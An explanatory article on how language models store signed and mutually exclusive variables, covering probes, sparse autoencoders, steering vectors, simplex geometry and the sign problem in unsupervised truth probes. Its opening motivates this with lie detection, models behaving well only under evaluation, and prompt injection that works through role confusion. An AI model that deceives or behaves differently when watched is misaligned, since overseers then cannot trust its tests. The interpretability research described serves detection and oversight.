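# How signed and mutually exclusive variables are represented and recovered from model internals

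## What are signed and mutually exclusive variables, and how are they read from a model?

A signed variable has two opposed values, such as true and false. A mutually exclusive variable (an exclusive variable, for short) has K values, of which at most one holds at a time. An example is the source of a word in a chatbot's input, which can be only one of the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool. A signed variable is an exclusive variable with K = 2 whose values are also opposites, so a single number could represent it, positive for one value and negative for the other.

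Several variables that matter for AI safety have this form. Catching a model in a lie requires knowing whether its internals mark a statement as true or false. Testing a model before release requires knowing whether its internals differ between evaluation and real deployment, since good behaviour that appears only under test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other data, can work when a model treats the planted text as if the user had written it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) therefore treats each token's role as one exclusive variable with five values: system, user, chain of thought (the model's written-out reasoning), assistant and tool.

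A model's answers give only indirect evidence about such variables, so researchers also try to read them from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They sometimes try to change the variables too, by editing those numbers.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. This list is a vector called the token's activation at that layer, written $h$ below.

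A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1 in the same space. The projection of $h$ on $u$ is the dot product

$$u \cdot h = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2 + \dots + u_dh_d,$$

a single signed number that gives the activation's position along the direction. On the account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that position reflects how salient a feature is in the input.

The expectation that variables correspond to directions at all goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, adopt, an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder,

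$$h = \sum_p \alpha_p u_p + \text{remainder},$$

with most of the weights $\alpha_p$ equal to zero on any one token. The weights may be negative. For a binary concept such as gender, the sign of the weight decides whether "king" or "queen" fits the context.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on the variable and on where one looks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that it becomes testable only once a researcher has fixed the model, the layer, the variable and the dataset. For example, linear classifiers applied to the activations of a small model trained on move sequences from games of Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. The signed variable that could be read cleanly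 from the activations was therefore whose stone it was, rather than its colour.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$g(h) = \theta \cdot h + \beta,$$

where $\theta$ is a learned direction and $\beta$ a learned offset. In the usual two-way case a score above zero counts as one value and a score below zero as the other. Scoring a whole prompt takes a little more. The procedure in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) is to run the prompt through the model, record the activation of every token at one layer, take the dot product of each with the probe's direction, and average the results. Exclusive variables with more than two values need more than one score. The role probe in *Prompt Injection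 as Role Confusion* returns a probability for each role, and the probabilities sum to one.

A difference in means skips the training. One averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies this method to valid and invalid arguments, among other pairs. It sorts the examples by the model's predicted labels rather than the correct ones, because it studies what the model takes to be valid. The method can work with very little data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once framed as deployment and once as evaluation. The researcher chooses which class is positive. That paper uses the positive sign for deployment, while *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses it for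 testing.

Both of these methods need labels for a variable that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W^\top h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a long list $z$ of latents, usually many more than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active latent by its own direction (a column of $D$), adds up the results, and adds a fixed bias $b$, which serves as a common reference point. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse, either by penalizing its size or by capping the number of active latents. The average number of latents active on a token is called the L0. *Position* (2025) motivates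 sparsity by noting that all the text on the internet spans a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence involves few of them. Zhu and colleagues point out that no latent can fall below zero in the three standard designs (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK). A reconstruction can therefore add a dictionary direction but never subtract one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the set of points it can reach, leaving the bias aside, as a cone.

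A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to an activation in order to change what the model does next. In the version that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use,

$$\tilde h = h + \kappa\,\alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\kappa$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the altered activation. Often the vector is simply a probe direction or a difference in means, put to a second use.

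A direction that reads a variable accurately can still fail to change the model's behaviour when it is added to the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a variable has formed in the activations, which a probe can test, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes separated evaluation from deployment well, yet adding the same direction at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of three models. Geometry is another reason for caution, because a classifier may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes.

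### Three ways to store a binary variable

In the city dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" is false. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because the researchers invented both names. The third sentence is an absent case, an input to which none of the variable's values applies. The dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 with invented names. About half of each group is negated ("is not located in"), so that the word "not" does not indicate which group a statement belongs to.

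Let $b$ be the activation of a sentence to which the truth variable does not apply. A model could represent truth and falsehood relative to $b$ in at least three ways.

A model could use one axis and separate true from false by sign, with true statements at $b + u$ and false ones at $b - u$. It could use two separate directions, with true statements at $b + u_T$ and false ones at $b + u_F$, where $u_T$ and $u_F$ do not point in opposite directions. Or it could use one direction that is either present or absent, with true statements at $b + u$ and false ones at $b$. It could also do the reverse and mark only false statements. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female, and concepts such as "is about an animal", whose only alternative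 is that the concept does not apply.

If a dataset contains only true and false statements, the class means cannot tell the three apart. This is plain algebra. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two means and $v$ their difference. Then

$$\mu_T - m = \tfrac12 v, \qquad \mu_F - m = -\tfrac12 v,$$

so after centring on $m$ the two classes point exactly opposite ways, with cosine −1, however the model stores them. Two points always lie on a line (they are the smallest simplex, a segment). Nor does the origin of the activation space settle where the neutral point lies, because, as Chris Olah remarks in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bias can shift the zero point of every feature.

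Staakess breaks the tie. In the table, $b$ is at the origin of a plane, every stored direction has length 1, and the two separate directions are at right angles.

| Storage | True | False | Absent case | Absent case on the line from false (0) to true (1) | Its distance from that line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, read by sign | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two separate directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
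| One direction, present or absent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the model uses one signed axis, the statement about the invented city falls halfway between the true and false statements. If it uses two directions, the statement falls off the line between true and false, and the three kinds of statement form a triangle. If it uses a single present-or-absent direction, the statement lands on top of the false ones. Researchers look for these patterns, though real activations scatter widely around such points and unequal lengths would move the 0.5.

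Staakess differs from Mâcon in familiarity as well as truth value, and unfamiliarity leaves strong traces of its own. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the difference between real and fake entities in six ways, including an SAE latent that fires on names the model does not recognise and the length of the name's input embedding, which exists before any layer has run. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) probes for the same difference in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and gets its best results just before the middle layers. If unfamiliarity has its own direction, it will move Staakess off the true–false line even when truth is a single axis, and the first row of the table will look like the second. A triangle of class means is therefore weaker evidence for two truth directions than it seems.

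One remedy is to use more than one kind of statement for the absent case. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares invented statements with fictional ones, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Neither kind has a real-world truth value, but the fictional statements have probably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers put 100 statements of one kind before a true sentence about a city and asked 21 models whether that sentence was correct. After invented statements, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the sentences it had previously called true (medians of 0.51 and 0.53 for two sets). The median was 0.27 after fictional statements, and 0.17 when these were limited to statements that are true within their fiction.

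"Neither true nor false" therefore covers at least two kinds of statement, those about fiction and those about invented names, and both are imperfect controls. Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific within its cartoon, and a model may well store that. Invented names are less of a concern. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers generate them from the letter statistics of real names and check city and country names against a geographical database and web searches, but notes that nobody can guarantee that a given string never appeared in the training data.

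### The default built into each tool

A binary probe trained on true and false statements returns one number, which places every input on one side or the other of a single axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the underlying assumption that support for a statement equals one minus support for its negation. Staakess, a made-up name, does not fit this assumption. In the first two rows of the table it scores near zero, which is hard to interpret because the model may have no support either way or the probe may be weak. In the third row it scores the same as a false statement, so a lie detector built on that probe would flag every made-up name as a lie.

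By default, a latent in a standard SAE represents a concept as present or absent. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs outside language, states the design goal that each latent should respond to one concept and stay near zero otherwise. This makes zero ambiguous for a signed variable, because a latent for "true" is zero both on Dharān, where the opposite value holds, and on Staakess, where no value holds. Distinguishing these cases requires another latent for "false", and one must then compare the two latents' decoder directions to learn whether they are opposed.

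Steering by subtracting a direction assumes that the negative of the direction represents the opposite value. Subtracting the truth direction twice from the true statement in the table, (1, 0), gives (−1, 0) in every row. With one axis, false statements are at exactly that point. With two directions, false statements are at (0, 1), and no statement in the example is at (−1, 0). With a present-or-absent direction, the steered activation goes past the false statements.

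A difference in means can hide the problem, because subtracting it from the average true statement gives the average false statement under all three schemes, by construction. The problem appears when steering starts from another point. With two directions, subtracting the difference from a statement at (0, 0), which is neither true nor false, gives (−1, 1), or "false" plus a negative amount of "true". Adding a direction may also fail to strengthen the concept it detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added.

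## How do networks lay out opposites and exclusive categories?

Centring always makes two class means point in opposite directions. With three or more exclusive categories, the angles between the centred means can vary, so they can carry information about the model, though less than one might expect, for simple algebraic reasons.

### The angle between exclusive categories

Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the mean activations of $K$ categories after subtracting their common average, so that they sum to zero. Suppose also that every pair is the same distance apart. By symmetry the vectors then share one length $r$, and every pair has the same cosine $c$. Expanding the squared length of the sum gives

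$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = Kr^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

A signed variable is the case of two categories ($K = 2$), whose directions are opposite (cosine −1). The directions for three categories are 120 degrees apart (cosine −1/2), and those for four point to the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart (cosine −1/3). With 100 categories the cosine is about −0.01, so the angle is hard to tell from a right angle.

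No other layout puts a larger angle between every pair of categories. The squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of $K$ unit vectors is at least $-1/(K-1)$.

If the centred means have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ whether or not they are equally spaced. For example, four categories in a plane at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have two pairs with cosine −1 and four with cosine 0. The average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. Showing that categories form a regular simplex therefore requires the individual cosines.

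Even the centred means do not show how the model stores the categories. Take $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, one per category, and subtract their average. Each squared length becomes $1 - 1/K$ and each dot product becomes $-1/K$, so the cosine is again $-1/(K-1)$. A model with $K$ separate directions, one present at a time, therefore has the same centred means as a model that arranges $K$ categories around a neutral centre. The two models differ when no category is present. With separate directions, that case lies $1/\sqrt{K}$ away from the centre of the simplex, which for $K = 2$ is the 0.71 that Staakess showed.

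The layout also limits which categories a single latent can pick out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one latent of a ReLU autoencoder can separate a category only if the convex hull of its points (the smallest convex region containing them) does not touch the hull of all the other points. Three categories at the corners of a triangle all pass this test. If they instead lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, the middle one fails because it lies between the other two, and isolating it takes two latents that fire together.

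### "Opposite" depends on the reference point

Suppose two classes share a mean of length 10 and differ by +1 and −1 along a perpendicular direction. Their means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and

$$\cos = \frac{100 - 1}{100 + 1} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98.$$

The two vectors are only 11 degrees apart, so they look almost identical. Subtracting the shared mean changes their cosine to −1. If the shared part had length 1 instead of 10, the uncentred cosine would be exactly 0, and the classes would look unrelated. The difference between the means is (0, 2) in every case, so the difference-in-means direction does not depend on the reference point, but whether two classes are "opposite" or "orthogonal" does.

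At a model's output, training does not choose a reference point. A language model turns its final activation $\lambda$ into next-token probabilities by taking the dot product with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$:

$$P(y) \propto \exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)).$$

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that adding the same constant vector to every $\gamma(y)$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the output vectors by any invertible matrix also leaves them unchanged, as long as one also multiplies $\lambda$ by the inverse transpose. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the origin of the output vectors or the angles between them.

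Their remedy is to choose a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular. One can change a word from English to French without changing the gender it expresses, so those two directions should meet at a right angle. In practice they use

$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b,$$

which amounts to whitening, that is, rescaling the output vectors until they vary equally in all directions. Their principle leaves other choices open, and they take the simplest. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) states the wider consequence: the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

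Moving the origin does not remove the neutral zone between two opposite attributes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes an attribute as a direction with a threshold, so that an input has the attribute when its projection exceeds the threshold. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, a single shift of the origin sets all the thresholds to zero without changing any input's attributes. Opposite directions are not linearly independent, so such a shift may not exist. Suppose "true" requires a projection above 0.3 on $u$, and "false" requires a projection above 0.3 on $-u$. Setting the first threshold to zero requires moving the origin to +0.3 along $u$, but setting the second to zero requires moving it to −0.3, so no single shift does both and the neutral zone remains.

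### Why a network might put two features on one axis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list $x$ of feature values into fewer numbers and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When feature $i$ alone is active at 1, the output for another feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$. With zero bias, a positive overlap between the two directions produces a false reading of $j$, but ReLU erases a negative one, so negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Without the ReLU, overlap of either sign causes error, and the linear networks never stored more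 features than they had dimensions.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With $W = [1, -1]$, the network stores $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, it restores both values exactly. If both are 0.8, it stores 0 and loses both features. Suppose the features are equally important and independent, each active with probability $p$. With zero bias, this antipodal layout has an expected squared error of $p^2/3$. Storing one feature perfectly and guessing the average for the other gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. The antipodal layout is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.1$ its error is about a ninth as large. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, trained ten networks at each setting, and found an abrupt switch between dropping a feature and storing it antipodally.

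Two mutually exclusive values can share an axis without loss because they are never active together. The features in these experiments were instead independent and rare. A network can put two rare, unrelated features at opposite ends of one axis because they are seldom active together, so a cosine of −1 between two directions is poor evidence that their meanings are opposed.

Larger toy networks produced other shapes. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on frequently active features kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two antipodal pairs. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspect that some of this neatness belongs to their toy setting. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) supports that caution,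 reporting that a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU networks form small polytopes, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles. (Weekdays in language models, for instance, can lie on a circle.)

The antipodal pairs do replicate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a toy network of this kind and found pairs with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. It then fitted sparse autoencoders to the network. In the better autoencoder, one latent matched both members of a pair almost perfectly, ignoring sign, but it fired on every sample containing one feature and on none containing the other. A matching score that ignores sign would count both features as recovered, although the latent detects only one.

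The simplex appears more cleanly in networks trained directly on exclusive labels. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. If training continues after an image classifier has stopped making errors on its training set, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the centred class means approach a regular simplex. This makes sense because the loss falls as the classes become easier to tell apart, and a regular simplex spreads the class means as widely as possible.

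It does not carry over directly to language models, which nobody trains on labels such as "user" and "tool". A model's whole vocabulary also cannot form a regular simplex, because that would take almost as many dimensions as there are tokens. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, has about 256,000 tokens, but its activations have only 2,048 dimensions.

### Opposites as directions between words

The most careful definitions for real language models come from the two papers by Park and colleagues. The 2023 paper defines binary concepts using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept has a linear representation if the differences between the output vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector. The multiples must be positive because "king" minus "queen" points the opposite way from "woman" minus "man". The researcher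 sets the sign by choosing whether to write the concept as male ⇒ female or female ⇒ male.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters and pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then projected the difference between the left-out pair's vectors onto it. They used 100,000 random word pairs as a baseline. The left-out differences aligned with the estimated direction for every concept except thing ⇒ part.

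The directions could also be used to detect concepts in text and to steer the model's predictions. The French ⇒ Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male ⇒ female direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male ⇒ female direction at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most probable next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five.

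All this supports a consistent direction from one value to the other. It does not locate the neutral point, because every measurement uses differences.

Exclusive variables with more than two values fit the scheme somewhat less well. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not independent, since a word that becomes French cannot also become Russian. If three languages form an equilateral triangle, two contrasts that start from the same language meet at 60° and so have cosine 1/2. The language contrasts in the experiment did have non-zero inner products with one another.

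### Categories as corners of a simplex

The 2025 paper by Park and colleagues moves from contrasts to single categories such as "is a bird". Let $\ell_w$ be the vector for category $w$, and $g(y)$ the whitened output vector of word $y$. Adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make animals more likely without favouring dogs over cats. For that to hold exactly, every animal word must have the same projection on the vector:

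$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \|\ell_w\|^2 \ \text{ if } y \text{ belongs to } w, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

This gives each category a length as well as a direction, so subtraction is meaningful and the contrast mammal ⇒ bird is $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$. An exclusive variable becomes the polytope with its category vectors at the corners. Park, Choe and colleagues state in a poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, that this polytope is a simplex if, for any probabilities assigned to the $K$ values, some activation produces them. "Simplex" here means only that the corners span $K - 1$ dimensions. The sides need not be equal, so the result does not imply cosines of $-1/(K-1)$.

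The theory predicts that the vectors for related categories have positive cosines with each other. Birds and mammals are both animals, so each of their vectors equals the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part. The shared "animal" component makes the two vectors similar when measured from the origin, and one has to subtract it to see the contrast between them.

The main test used Gemma-2B and WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. WordNet supplied 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then projected the remaining 30% and a set of random words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and the random words near 0.

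They then added contrast vectors to the final activation. The plant ⇒ animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the log-odds for individual word pairs often shifted considerably. The change in log-odds is the same for every prompt because it depends only on the contrast vector and the output vectors. The experiment therefore tests only how the output vectors are arranged, not the earlier layers.

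### Do random categories form simplices too?

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the published code on five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated things. The plots showed simplices much like those for animals. Plots for real animal categories also showed similar simplices after a random matrix replaced the model's output vectors.

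Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions their cosine is about 0, give or take $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 in Gemma-2B. Whitening pushes word vectors further towards right angles. Centring a handful of nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length produces a nearly regular simplex, whatever they stand for, so one should expect a simplex by default. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) likewise lists the polytopes among several proposed structures that lacked a comparison with random data.

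Park agreed on the forum that the original experiments had too few baselines, and added several in a revised version. The most useful baseline shuffles the output vectors among the words, so the vectors grouped under "mammal" are an arbitrary set.

After shuffling, held-out words project near 0 on their category's vector instead of near 1. This seems to be the most important control for simplices, because the means of any few lists of words form a simplex, but held-out words land near a corner only when the category is real. The three-dimensional plots of simplices do not show this difference, and even for real categories the plotted words scatter somewhat around the corners.

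The predicted right angle between a category's vector and the step from it to a subcategory's vector also appears in shuffled data when the subcategory's words are a strict subset of the category's, so in that setting it is an artefact of the estimation. When the researchers drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Replacing the parent with a random category also removed the right angle. These controls are fairly good evidence that the right angle in hierarchies is not just an artefact.

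In the same exchange, the post predicted that words for joy would have negative projections on the sadness vector, but it reported projections around zero. Park estimated a vector for each emotion and got a cosine of +0.22 between them. Both vectors start from the average word, and joy and sadness lie on the same side of it, presumably because both are emotions. Subtracting the sadness vector from an activation would therefore also slightly lower its projection on joy, whereas adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector raises joy relative to sadness.

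Opposites also tend to appear in similar sentences, which may be part of the reason. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of hierarchies to which words occur together, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) similarly links the geometry of representations to symmetry in language statistics.

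### Points inside the simplex

A model reading a text often cannot be sure which category applies, and a point inside a simplex can represent that uncertainty. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on token sequences from generators that are always in exactly one of several hidden states. The state affects which token the generator emits next. An ideal observer sees only the tokens, so it assigns a probability to each state and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token. With three states, the three probabilities sum to one and so define a point in a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered that point, including the fractal pattern that the points form over many sequences.

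In such a layout the activation is approximately

$$h \approx c + p_1v_1 + \dots + p_Kv_K,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of state $k$ and $c$ is a constant. The corners stand for certainty and the interior for doubt. This adds a second meaning to the midpoint between two classes. Besides statements like the one about Staakess, a statement about a real but obscure town may fall there because the model gives true and false equal odds, and a probe along the axis cannot tell the two cases apart. The probabilities always sum to one, so a model with this layout would need an extra corner, or a direction outside the simplex, to represent "none of these".

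### Concept geometry inside the network

Park and colleagues studied the final layer and left open the geometry of the earlier layers, where most probing and steering takes place. Work from 2026 has begun to examine those layers, and it complicates the view that the axes are separate and fixed.

Ma and Wolfinger define concepts as regions of activation space rather than directions. The output layer divides the space into cells, one for each token, according to which token gets the highest score. Each cell is a concept, and a category is a union of cells. A flat boundary can separate any two cells, but it cannot always separate two categories. Under this definition, categories are exclusive if their regions do not overlap, so they need not lie in opposite directions or at the corners of a simplex.

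Context also shifts how models represent concepts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that stressed, for example, feelings or a typical situation. Different words moved in different directions. Across models and depths, the most common direction of movement explained only 7–15% of the variance, and abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. Angles between category means measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another, which is a reason to repeat the measurement across contexts before treating a layout as a general property of the model.

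Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) show in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* that the axes for signed variables overlap. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each axis was the average difference over ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 360 words on the axes had correlations of 0.3 to just over 0.8 with human ratings. If the axes were perpendicular and equal in length, any three components would explain about 9% of the variance among them. The top three components explained more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The leading component was close to a good–bad axis.

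Because of this overlap, when the researchers steered a word along one axis, the model's rating of that word also shifted on other axes, in proportion to the cosine between them. For example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful should also make the model more likely to call it soft. These shifts were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the effects of steering on the intended axis. An axis labelled true–false could similarly overlap substantially with a good–bad axis, and a cosine between two class means would not reveal it.

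The researchers steered in both directions along each axis, then reversed the sign of the backward results and averaged them with the forward ones. Any difference in strength between the two directions disappears in that average.

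## How does a probe know which end of an axis is which?

A supervised probe gets its sign from its labels. If a researcher codes true statements as 1 and false ones as 0, training produces a direction along which true statements score higher than false ones. Swapping the codes and retraining produces the same axis pointing the other way, with an equally good fit.

Labels are not always available, though. People may not know the answers, or may suspect that a model represents some of them better than its human raters do. Unsupervised methods therefore search for an axis using only activations. They can find one, but they don't determine which end is which.

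### Why an unsupervised axis has no sign

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector $v$ along which centred data $x_i$ vary most, by maximising $\sum_i (v \cdot x_i)^2$. Squaring removes the sign, so $v$ and $-v$ explain the same variance. Software returns one of the two, but which one it returns gives no information about the variable.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied PCA to contrast pairs. They paired each yes–no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other false, but the method needs no labels for which is true. They recorded the activation of the last token in each version, then subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", to remove the difference between the two words. This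 gave $\phi^+$ for "Yes" and $\phi^-$ for "No". The top principal component of the differences $\phi^+ - \phi^-$ splits the questions into two groups, ideally those whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, but it does not show which group is which.

Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the same pairs. The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for its outputs on the two versions, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

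$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also satisfy it, but the confidence term penalizes them. To answer a question, one averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

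Now reverse the probe by changing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$. Every output $p$ becomes $1 - p$.

| Outputs $p^+$, $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| reversed: 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| reversed: 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the first case the loss is the same either way. In the second it is lower for the reversed probe, because the confidence term shrinks when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. The loss is therefore lower for whichever orientation makes the two outputs sum to less than one, whether or not that orientation matches the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removes this asymmetry by including $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ in the minimum. Both orientations of the second case then have a loss of 0.02,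 and reversing the probe never changes the loss.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that the probe's decision depends only on whether $\theta \cdot (\phi^+ - \phi^-)$ is positive, since the offset $b$ cancels. Negating $\theta$ therefore reverses every answer, so a probe that was right 71% of the time would be right 29% of the time.

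### Choosing the sign

The usual fix is to choose the orientation using labels after all. Burns and colleagues scored both orientations on the test set and kept the more accurate one. With the orientation chosen this way, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a supervised probe gave 83.7%.

Using labels to choose the sign adds only one bit of information per probe, but it affects how to interpret the results, because no accuracy chosen this way can fall below 50%. Fry and colleagues also tested random directions, which averaged 64% over four models and five datasets, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for supervised probes. A random direction is as likely as its negative, so its expected accuracy would be 50% without labels to choose the sign. Random directions with well-chosen signs therefore achieved about two thirds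 of CCS's margin over chance.

A good probe needs few labels to determine which end of its axis is which. If it separates the two answers with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over nine independent labelled questions picks the right orientation 98% of the time. With 60% accuracy, the vote is right 73% of the time.

The labelled questions must also resemble the unlabelled ones, and a change of context alone can make them too different. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually beats chance when the context is empty, but usually does worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. A probe that is reliably below chance has found something informative but has the sign reversed, and labels from short prompts would not reveal the reversal.

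Burns and colleagues also describe how to find the sign without labels, using conjunctions. Suppose the probe puts "Mâcon is in France" in one group and "Dharān is in Ecuador" in the other. If the axis is truth, exactly one sentence is true, so "Mâcon is in France and Dharān is in Ecuador" must be false. The group the probe puts this combined sentence in is therefore the false one. As a check, joining the sentences with "or" should give a true sentence. The method works because "and" and "or", unlike negation, are not symmetric between truth and falsehood.

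This method assumes that the model works out whether compound sentences are true and represents this along the same axis it uses for simple ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that the method could work in principle but don't report testing it. Even if it works, it would orient an axis for a character's beliefs just as well as an axis for truth, since someone who rejects one of two statements should also reject their conjunction.

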